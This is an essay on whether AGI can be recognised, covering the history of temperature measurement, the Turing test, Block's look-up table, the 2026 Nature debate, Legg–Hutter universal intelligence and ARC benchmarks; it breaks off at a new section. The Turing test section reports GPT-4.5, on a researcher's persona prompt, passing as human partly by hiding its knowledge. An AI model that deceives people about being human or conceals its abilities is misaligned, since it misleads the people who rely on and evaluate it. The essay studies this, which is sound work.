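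Experts can make expensive mistakes about such signs. In the 1570s the explorer Martin Frobisher shipped more than a thousand tons of rock from the Canadian Arctic to England after one assayer reported gold in an early sample, though others had found none. Repeated attempts to smelt the rock eventually convinced everyone that it was worthless. People discovered this mistake without understanding gold's atomic structure, more than three centuries before the discovery of the proton.

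Most people leave these judgements to specialists. Putnam points out that someone can wear a gold ring without being able to tell that it is gold, because she can ask an expert if she is in doubt. Asking an expert can't yet settle whether a machine has general intelligence, because the experts disagree.

Samples are also less useful if they have nothing important in common. People long used the word "jade" for what turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. If intelligence in people and animals is really a collection of unrelated abilities, as Alison Gopnik suspects, whether a machine has the same thing would depend on which ability one meant, just as whether a new green stone is made of the same stuff as jade depends on which mineral one meant.

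### Thermometers before a theory of heat

People once disagreed about how to measure temperature as well as about what it was, which makes it a closer parallel to intelligence than gold is. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how people first judged temperature by touch alone. The earliest instruments, thermoscopes, showed air or liquid expanding in a glass vessel and had no numbers on them. People trusted them because they matched touch in obvious cases, such as snow and boiling water. They later came to trust thermoscopes more than touch, because the same lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, but produces a single reading on a thermoscope.

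Adding a numerical scale was harder. NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* quote the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that each craftsman marked thermometers by his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". A common scale needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. But confirming that water always boils at the same temperature seemed to require a thermometer that already had a scale. Experimenters used crude instruments to find events that were roughly constant, built better instruments from those, and used them to check the events again. This showed them that carefully heated water can go well past its usual boiling point without boiling. The temperature of the steam above it was steadier, so they used that as the fixed point instead.

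Even with both ends fixed, thermometers disagreed in the middle. A maker would mark the level of the liquid at freezing as 0 and at boiling as 100, then divide the distance into equal parts. The NYU notes give Chang's figures for three liquids in the same five situations:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

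When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26. To decide between them, we would have to know which liquid expands evenly as the temperature rises, but to find that out, we would have to measure the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

The online discussion *On Inventing Temperature and the realness of properties* includes an objection to testing thermometers by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and seeing which one reads 50. The test works only if water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, whatever its starting temperature. That is not exactly true, and nobody could have checked it without a thermometer they already trusted.

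In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress in measuring temperature without relying on any theory of heat, by testing whether thermometers of the same type gave the same readings. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, but air thermometers still gave consistent readings when he changed the density of the air inside. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that this consistency was a minimum requirement, because one situation can't have several temperatures. Regnault had not proved that air expands evenly, since instruments of one type could all share an error, but he had a good reason to prefer air to mercury.

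Agreement between different methods could also count against an instrument. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them, and his critics thought the temperatures he reported were much too high. The NYU notes quote Chang's judgement that each of the critics' methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. The critics' methods were more convincing mainly because they agreed with one another.

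Chang calls this gradual correction epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast, introducing an interview with him, describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using what one finds to correct it. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based a temperature scale on the theory of heat, and physicists used the theory to make small corrections to air thermometers. By then they had been measuring temperature usefully for well over a century.

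They could do this because anyone could boil another pot of water and try again. Their instruments also used different substances, so they were less likely to all be wrong in the same way. And all three thermometers in the table put the five situations in the same order, differing only in the distances between them.

### The seagull test

*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) gives a parable that supports step 2 better than Meno's paradox does. On a large Nordic island, the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers try to define flying. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, staying up for a long time, because clouds, smoke and balloons do that, and having wings and feathers, because penguins have them. So they give up on a definition and rely on the one example they are sure of, the seagull.

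Their Seagull Test uses two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other a machine that its inventor says can fly. The philosophers may try any experiment they like, but they can watch only the screens. They certify that the machine flies if they can never tell which is which, and otherwise pass no judgement. French modelled this on Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as human.

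The Seagull Test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but helicopters, jets, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps seagulls from elsewhere would also fail it. French concludes that the philosophers have only a test for flight "as practiced by a Nordic seagull". They cannot tell which of a seagull's habits matter. With a theory of flight, they would know whether dipping in mid-air is essential to flying or just something seagulls do. French suggests that AI likewise needs a theory of intelligence, not just a test.

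The philosophers lack a theory of flight, but they have also seen just one kind of flying animal, and they refuse to certify anything without absolute certainty. If bats and albatrosses reached the island, the philosophers could learn a good deal by comparing them, much as Regnault did by comparing thermometers. If a helicopter took off from the beach, crossed the bay against the wind and returned with a passenger, the islanders would have good reason to say that it had flown, even if they knew no aerodynamics. A hot-air balloon would be harder to judge, because the philosophers have already ruled out children's balloons, but most of us would say that the people in the basket were flying.

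### One species and its relatives

Intelligence is more like flight on the island than like temperature. The billions of people alive provide much less variety than we might expect from their number, because they belong to one species and have similar brains, bodies and childhoods. People's scores on different intelligence tests tend to agree, but psychologists built and checked those tests on people, so the agreement does not show that the tests work on machines. For example, people who are good at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies, but a calculator can do arithmetic and has no vocabulary. Regnault's comparisons had a similar limit. They went up to only about 340°C, so they could not show how well an air thermometer would work in one of Wedgwood's kilns.

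French ranks intelligence upwards from spiders through sparrows, dogs, monkeys and eight-year-old children to adults, and thinks a good test of intelligence should reflect such differences of degree. People were making rankings like this long before anyone had studied a neuron, which is some evidence that they can recognise intelligence in other species without a theory of it. But the order is much less secure than it is for temperature, where mercury and alcohol thermometers gave the same order for any two pots of water. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds in the autumn and finds many of them months later. A test of memory for hiding places would rank it above most people, though almost any other test would rank it far below them.

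Researchers have also given animals something like the Seagull Test. In early experiments that required apes to pull in food with a string, gibbons did badly and seemed less intelligent than chimpanzees. In the 1960s Benjamin Beck realised that a gibbon's long, hooked hand, which evolved for swinging from branches, can't easily pick up a string from a flat surface. He raised the strings, and the gibbons solved the problem. Beck needed to know about gibbons' hands to correct the test, but he didn't need a theory of intelligence.

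That was relatively easy because gibbons are our close relatives and want the food for the same reason we would. An AI system has no hunger and often no body, and much of what it knows may come from text people wrote. It is harder to guess which parts of a test would unfairly hinder such a system, as the flat surface hindered the gibbons, or unfairly help it.

Step 2 is therefore too strong, but a weaker version holds: without an account of intelligence, people can recognise clear cases, but unfamiliar and borderline cases are hard. A machine that could learn any job people gave it as quickly as a capable adult, and kept doing so for years, would be about as clear a case as the helicopter. A machine that proved new theorems but could not learn to run a small shop would be much harder to judge, and so would one whose abilities hardly overlapped with ours. Step 3 must become weaker too, because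 the revised premise implies only that we might fail to recognise some forms of AGI, not that we could not recognise it.

An account of intelligence would help with the hard cases, but it might not settle all of them. Biologists know in great detail how viruses reproduce but still disagree about whether viruses are alive.

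## Inferring intelligence from behaviour

People judge a new colleague's intelligence by what she says and does. They don't examine her brain, and they wouldn't know what to look for if they did. If the same kind of evidence is good enough for machines, people could recognise AGI without an account of human intelligence, perhaps even in some of the unfamiliar cases where, on the weaker version of step 2, they would have trouble.

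### Turing's game

The best-known proposal of this kind is Alan Turing's. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) asks "Can machines think?" but declines to define "machine" or "think". He says that if the definitions followed ordinary usage, the answer would depend on something like a Gallup poll, which he considers absurd, so he replaces the question with a game.

In the first version of Turing's game, a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator, who cannot see them and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asks whether a computer could take over the man's part. In the version that most researchers now use, the interrogator questions a person and a computer, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

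Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that the words "intelligence" and "intelligent" hardly appear in Turing's paper outside its title. Turing thought the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and expected that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without anyone contradicting them. On Rapaport's reading, the imitation game describes how people come to judge that something thinks, and passing it does not establish what the machine really is. But Turing also compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". This suggests he thought good questions could expose some kinds of imitation.

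Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. People have often treated this prediction as a pass mark.

### The 2025 test

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time. After five minutes, she had to say which was the person, how confident she was and why. The analysis covers 1,023 games, and the median game had only eight messages.

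Three of the systems were large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The fourth was ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that searches the user's message for key words and returns a stock reply. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak system.

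Some models received a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and supplied the rules and some recent news. The longer "persona" prompt also described a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses a little slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and usually replies in fewer than five words. The software delayed each reply to imitate reading and typing.

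The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human:

| System and prompt | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

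A machine that interrogators could not tell from a person would score about 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly higher, so interrogators found it more convincing than the humans it competed with. Llama scored 56 per cent, which was not significantly different from chance. Jones and Bergen conclude that both models passed.

Turing's 70 per cent would be a much easier standard. GPT-4.5 and Llama met it even with the minimal prompt, since interrogators identified them correctly less than two-thirds of the time. ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, nearly met the standard among Prolific volunteers, who identified it correctly 73 per cent of the time.

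The interrogators mostly weren't testing intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they typed something strange or tried to override the model's instructions. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. The persona prompt told GPT-4.5 that it lacked wide knowledge and shouldn't pretend otherwise, so the model passed partly by hiding what it could do. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

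Jones and Bergen accept that the game tests how humanlike a system is rather than testing intelligence directly, much as the Seagull Test detects only seagull-like flight. They also say that longer games or expert interrogators might give different results. Participants who researched language models were not consistently better at spotting them, but the study may have included too few real experts to tell.

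### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that human judges make a poor standard for intelligence. They can be gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, the program he had invented. Judges can also be prejudiced, and reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. Block therefore considers a definition that doesn't rely on a judge. Assuming we could say exactly what makes a reply sensible, a system would be intelligent if it could reply sensibly to whatever anyone typed. He argues that this definition would still be wrong.

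Ned Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length and store the list in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further remark, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and again types the next line. Every reply is sensible because the programmers approved it in advance. But the machine only searches a list, and any intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers.

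Nobody could build it. If a conversation is 300 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000 choices for the first word, 10,000 for the second and so on:

10,000³⁰⁰ = (10⁴)³⁰⁰ = 10¹²⁰⁰

Most possible sequences of words are gibberish, but even without them there would be too many conversations to store. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10³⁰⁰ conversations of 300 words, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

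The example still proves that no amount of sensible behaviour guarantees intelligence. How a system produces the behaviour also matters, though the system needn't work as we do. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and whose films we enjoy, but whose minds work by quite different mechanisms from ours. He says that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism".

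Behaviour can be excellent evidence of intelligence without guaranteeing it, and the size of Block's table matters in judging how strong that evidence is. If each of the eight messages in a typical game of the 2025 test had five words, there would be 10¹⁶⁰ possible sequences. Llama-3.1-405B stores its training in about 4 × 10¹¹ numbers, so it cannot have been looking up whole conversations. It must have been using regularities in language, and perhaps in what language describes, to reply to remarks that were new to it. This rules out Block's explanation, but it falls well short of showing that the model was intelligent.

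The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in comments on Daily Nous, calls the table's size "beside the point". He argues that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, how large such a system must be is an open question, and he cites language models as proof that it need not be larger than the visible universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which his opponents dispute.

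### The argument in *Nature*

His opponents were Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* comment whose answer is yes. Their case has roughly five premises:

1. People have general intelligence, although no individual can do every cognitive task.
2. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Clear cases, such as people on one side and pocket calculators on the other, show roughly how much is enough.
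3. It depends on what a system can do, whatever the system is made of and whether or not it works like a brain.
4. We attribute general intelligence to other people because of their behaviour, and we should judge machines by the same evidence.
5. The best language models provide as much of this evidence as we ask of people, or more.

They conclude that these models have general intelligence "by reasonable standards". The first premise means that a machine doesn't have to be perfect or know everything, since no person meets those conditions.

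Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the fifth premise into three tiers. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the lowest as basic literacy and adequate conversation, about what the Turing test requires. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning, and the highest tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two tiers and that very few people reach the third.

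They also answer objections by comparing the models with people. They cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, against the claim that intelligence needs a body. They compare the models' tendency to make things up with people's false memories. They accept that models need far more examples than a child does, but argue that slower learning doesn't mean less ability, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one.

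The chess reply is the weakest of these because it works only for a skill that someone already has. AGI is also supposed to be able to learn an unfamiliar job, so a machine that needs vastly more practice than a person may lack part of general intelligence. Daniel Story, another contributor to Daily Nous, finds a similar problem with the reply about bodies. He points out that the comment first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, then dismisses some of those tasks as a human bias.

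*Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply on a philosophy blog, argues that the question is flawed because human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. A machine could be far better than any person at some of these abilities and much worse at others, in which case the second premise leaves unclear what would be enough.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) thinks the definition cannot separate intelligence from a good imitation. He argues that relying on it is like defining gold as a yellow metal and then announcing that you have found some. He also denies that there is any evidence to weigh. He points out that nobody asks whether real magic best explains the conjurors Penn and Teller's tricks, because we know they use sleight of hand. He believes that computers' methods can likewise only simulate intelligence,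 because computers respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning.

We can dismiss the conjurors quickly because we know that sleight of hand cannot produce real magic, but nobody knows as confidently which physical processes can produce intelligence. A scientist who knew only that a neuron responds to chemicals and voltages would have little reason to expect a brain to understand anything. So Feser needs a separate argument that computation cannot produce understanding. If he has one, AGI is impossible and the behaviour of language models is irrelevant, but otherwise that behaviour still needs explaining.

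### How the behaviour arose

Maudlin objects mainly to the fourth premise. He agrees that we attribute intelligence to someone by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals. But such an inference should use all the evidence, and we know more about a person than what she says. We know that she has a human brain, as we do, and can usually tell that she isn't reading the answers from her phone.

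Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if he knew that many people had worked hard on making imitation apples and that some might be in the shop. Engineers have worked hard on making computers produce humanlike text, so the same paragraph is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a language model than from a person. Maudlin denies that saying so is a bias against machines.

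Maudlin is right about this, and the comparisons with people in the *Nature* comment don't answer him. But imitation apples only give a shopper reason to look more closely, for instance by cutting one open. Another contributor asked Maudlin whether good enough results could ever persuade him that a machine was intelligent. He said that output alone could not, and cited the look-up table. The table shows only that output can't make us certain that a machine is intelligent, and we are rarely certain that an apple is real either.

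In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues compare people and language models as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. He says we don't fully know how the mind works and have no alternative explanation for people's intelligent behaviour. Engineers built language models and know their operating principle, which he describes as the "statistical optimization of token prediction". A token is a word or part of a word. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do, without supposing that they understand anything. He says that to establish AGI, we would need evidence that a machine's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone".

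During training, a program gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and slightly adjusts the model's numbers to make the real one more likely. It does this an enormous number of times. We therefore know what training rewards, but not what the model has learned to do in order to predict well. Similarly, a teacher who knows that a student wants only high marks can't tell from this whether she memorised old exam papers or learned the subject.

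The training objective cannot explain differences between models that share it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both learned to predict tokens, but with the minimal prompt, interrogators judged GPT-4o to be human in 21 per cent of games and GPT-4.5 in 36 per cent. Developers also adjust such models by rewarding some replies over others, so prediction is only part of their training.

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out how it does something. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* cites Anthropic's work on "induction heads". These are small parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token in the text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a story introduces a character with an invented name, an induction head can help the model complete the name later, even if the name never occurred in training. No programmer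 wrote this mechanism, and nobody could have deduced it from the training objective alone. Although the ability is very modest, explaining it took a separate investigation.

Leon Bergen, a co-author of the *Nature* comment (not the Bergen who ran the Turing test), told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. A complete list of a model's numbers, like Jonas and Kording's record of every transistor, is not enough on its own to explain how the system works.

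Even a complete explanation would not rule out intelligence in the way Vannacci suggests. If a known mechanism left no room for intelligence, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists explained exactly how the brain produces speech. Vannacci could reply that people count as intelligent whatever the explanation turns out to be, because we got the concept from them. But then a machine should also count if its mechanism is similar enough in the ways that matter. Knowing the mechanism would not disqualify it, just as knowing exactly how a calculator adds does not mean that it isn't adding.

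### The same evidence, two conclusions

A narrower point in Vannacci's letter still holds. Language models learned from human writing, so we would expect them to write like humans whether or not they are intelligent. We can use Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, to work out how much this weakens human-like writing as evidence of intelligence.

Let I stand for "the system has general intelligence" and B for the impressive behaviour. Then

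P(I given B) = P(B given I) × P(I) ÷ [P(B given I) × P(I) + P(B given not-I) × P(not-I)]

Suppose two people both start by thinking that the system is as likely as not to be intelligent, and that an intelligent system would have a 0.9 chance of behaving this way. The first thinks a mere imitation would manage it 1 per cent of the time. Her answer is

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.455, or about 99 per cent.

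The second thinks an imitation would manage it 60 per cent of the time. His answer is

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 60 per cent.

The two people saw the same behaviour, started with the same opinion and did the arithmetic correctly. They disagree only about how easily something without intelligence could have produced that behaviour. Chen and colleagues reason more like the first person, and Maudlin more like the second. The starting opinion also matters. If both people had started at 10 per cent, the first would have ended at 91 per cent and the second at 14 per cent.

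Chen and colleagues say that no single test is decisive but that "evidence accumulates". With the second person's numbers, each success multiplies the odds of intelligence by only 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Twelve successes would take him from even odds to above 99 per cent if they were independent, but they aren't. A system that can imitate a good history essay can probably imitate a good geography essay too, so the second essay adds little evidence.

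Better evidence comes from tasks that a system would be unlikely to manage by imitation, such as problems whose answers nobody has published, though it is not always easy to tell which problems these are. In early 2026, researchers who had used AI on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős warned, in a passage posted on Leiter Reports, that AI-assisted solutions to four such problems had been announced as new and then turned out to repeat published results. The models may have found those solutions independently, but a correct proof that did not draw on earlier work would be much stronger evidence of intelligence.

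Some mistakes by language models barely change the odds that the models are intelligent. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter reports that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He explains that the models learned from judges' written opinions, which leave out many of the real reasons for a decision. A system that merely imitated the opinions would make this mistake, but so would an intelligent person who had only read them, as the law students show.

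This changes what we can claim in step 2. The two people disagree about the chance that imitation would produce the behaviour, which depends mostly on the machine. Researchers can investigate this without an account of human intelligence by searching the machine's training data for the answers it gave, setting it problems written after its training ended, and tracing what happens inside it. They would need something closer to such an account if they found out exactly how the machine solved the problems and still disagreed about whether to call it imitation.

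### Strange intelligence

The two people also agreed that an intelligent system would behave this way nine times out of ten, but that number is doubtful too for a machine very unlike us. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call human intelligence "familiar" and expect machine intelligence to be "strange", meaning that it will combine superhuman abilities with failures that hardly any person would make, sometimes within the same subject. An intelligence can be familiar outwardly, because it acts like us, or inwardly, because it works like us. On their account, the Turing test checks only for outward familiarity, and only in conversation.

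They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments, and call it more general when it works across a wider range of both. Because there are countless goals and environments and no agreed way to weight them, they don't think anyone can rank all intelligent things on a single scale. People cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, for example, and would do badly on a test designed around dolphins' abilities.

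If intelligence were measured on a single scale, one absurd mistake might be enough to put a machine near the bottom. Image-recognition systems can mislabel a photograph after a change too slight for people to see, and many critics took this as proof that the systems had never learned what the objects were. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that such systems were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as evidence that they lack general intelligence.

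The economist Gary Smith asked chatbots to draw a possum and label five parts of its body. According to a contributor to Leiter Reports, they drew a good possum but placed the labels almost at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. Another contributor replied that developers had probably trained the parts that handle images separately and joined them to the language model afterwards. If so, the mistake resembles the gibbons' failure to pick up a string from a flat surface, because it shows a real limitation but not the one it first seemed to show.

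Brilliant results can mislead in the same way. Language models score above the human average on some IQ tests, but psychologists have validated those tests only on people. A teenager who wins an Olympiad medal could almost certainly learn to run a small shop, but we can't assume this about a machine with the same result. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by citing results from several fields. But their expert tier is mostly the kind of work that universities examine, which is a small part of what people can do.

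Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against drawing conclusions from a single task or a few similar ones, but they don't say that errors never count. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell asks why language models can answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another. If a model did this often, in many subjects, it would be good evidence that the model was matching the wording rather than working out the answer. A single error, such as one badly labelled possum, is poor evidence for such a general conclusion.

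We could learn a lot about a strange intelligence from a wide enough range of tests. But on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, we couldn't use them to determine whether the machine had general intelligence until someone had specified which goals and environments it needed to handle.

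## Definitions and tests of general intelligence in machines

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone can weight all possible goals and environments against one another. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had tried to do this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure does not refer to people, so if it worked, we could use it to judge a machine's intelligence without an account of the human mind.

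### Every environment a computer could simulate

Legg and Hutter first define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts, such as a program or a person. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing.

In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A right guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. An intelligent player who kept seeing two heads would suspect that the coins were biased and start guessing two.

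Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results in all environments into one score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence". Each μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program could describe. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones.

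Suppose there were only three environments: two simple games that take 3 and 5 bits to describe, and a version of chess that takes 20 (real chess would need far more). Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and about one in a million. An agent that earned 0.6 in each simple game and nothing at chess would score 0.6 × 1/8 + 0.6 × 1/32, or about 0.094. A perfect chess player that earned nothing in the other games would score about 0.000001. Legg and Hutter accordingly give Deep Blue a very low score, below that of a crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one.

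Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that if every possible task counted equally, all learning methods would do equally well on average. This is because for every task where a sensible guess succeeded, there would be another where it failed.

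Legg and Hutter justify their own weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests also rely on this principle. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and its next number is 58. Legg and Hutter accept that the simplest hypothesis is sometimes wrong. In their example, saying "yes" is still the intelligent choice when a man has handed you a $10 note each time you said it, even though he shoots you the thirteenth time.

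*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Intelligence may well involve preferring simple explanations, but that leaves open how strong the preference should be. Halving an environment's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it is a natural choice for a computer scientist, but it gives almost no weight to any single environment as complicated as a shop or a hospital ward.

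The definition also measures only results. In a later paper, Leike and Hutter note that an agent could score highly just by memorising the best opening moves, if distant rewards count for little. Block's machine, which looks up every reply, would therefore count as intelligent.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding K requires ruling out every shorter program that might describe the environment. Some of those programs will run for a very long time without finishing, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition needn't be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that would allow a shorter description, and they can check for many such patterns but not all. A test of intelligence could similarly use a sample of environments. The computer scientists José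 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later designed such a test, which generates interactive environments for agents of very different speeds and abilities.

Even an exact calculation of a machine's Υ would not show whether the machine was human-level, because nobody knows what a person's Υ is. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people might score lower than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

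### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a language had a built-in command for playing chess, the description of chess would be very short. In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine can increase K by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two, and say that program will be short for reasonable machines. But adding only 20 bits to an environment's K divides its weight by about a million.

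Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly this can distort the score. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the formula's weights. AIXI has the highest possible score on its own reference machine.

Suppose AIXI's first move is to go left. A computer could simulate an environment in which an agent that goes left first never earns any reward, and an agent that makes any other first move always earns the maximum. On some reference machines, the program for this environment is so short that it has 99 per cent of the total weight. AIXI then scores 1 per cent or less, while any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 99 per cent.

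The same trick can give almost any agent a high score, even one that does nothing. It requires giving most of the weight to an environment that permanently stops all reward if the agent ever acts, and otherwise behaves normally. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Hutter had invented AIXI and, with Legg, the score itself, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate its flaws.

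They call these reference machines unnatural, having chosen them to produce absurd results, but they could not say which machines are natural. Markus Müller had tried to identify the natural ones by how easily each machine could imitate the others, but his method turned out to have no solution. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of standard. Researchers could agree to use an ordinary programming language, which would make absurd results unlikely. They would still be in the position of the thermometer makers Halley complained about, since another group could reasonably agree on a different language and rank the same systems differently.

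### How quickly a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a system's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes Chollet's alternative measure as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks.

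Chollet's formula averages a system's scores over a chosen range of tasks. The score on each task is higher the further the system had to go beyond what it had already seen, and lower the more built-in knowledge and practice it needed. If two people new to a board game reach the same standard, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, the first has shown more intelligence by this measure. Chen and colleagues disagreed in *Nature*, arguing that slow learning does not imply less ability.

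Chollet measures knowledge and practice using the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate his formula exactly either. As a practical test, he made a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People find most of the puzzles easy. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of a harder, private set.

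A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive. According to the AGI Society, the system being tested has to explore an unfamiliar environment and find out how it works and what the goal is, without instructions in words. In September 2026, the organisation ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one piece of connecting software, or "harness", and 99.9 per cent with another.

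The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher one came from ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which let Astra keep its earlier reasoning from one request to the next. Krakauer argues more generally that testing a model without its usual tools is like testing a literate person's intelligence while "forbidding them to write anything down". The lower score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher one may better reflect what Astra can do in practice.

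Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. This is impressive by Chollet's standard, which rewards learning from little experience. But counting actions leaves out what the model learned in training, and Chollet's formula is meant to account for prior knowledge. A person who had spent years playing similar games would also need fewer actions, and we would not attribute all of the difference to intelligence.

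ARC Prize says that it aims to measure progress towards systems that acquire new skills efficiently, and that even a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove that a system is AGI. One reason is that Chollet defines intelligence relative to a range of tasks. A system that quickly learns small interactive puzzles might not learn a trade as quickly.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' scores on earlier versions of ARC with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. Models with higher ARC scores often did not have higher ratings. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt benchmarks of intelligence. That reason is rather weak, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or length, but the result does mean that ARC scores are a poor guide to how useful people will find a model.

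### Comparing machines with people

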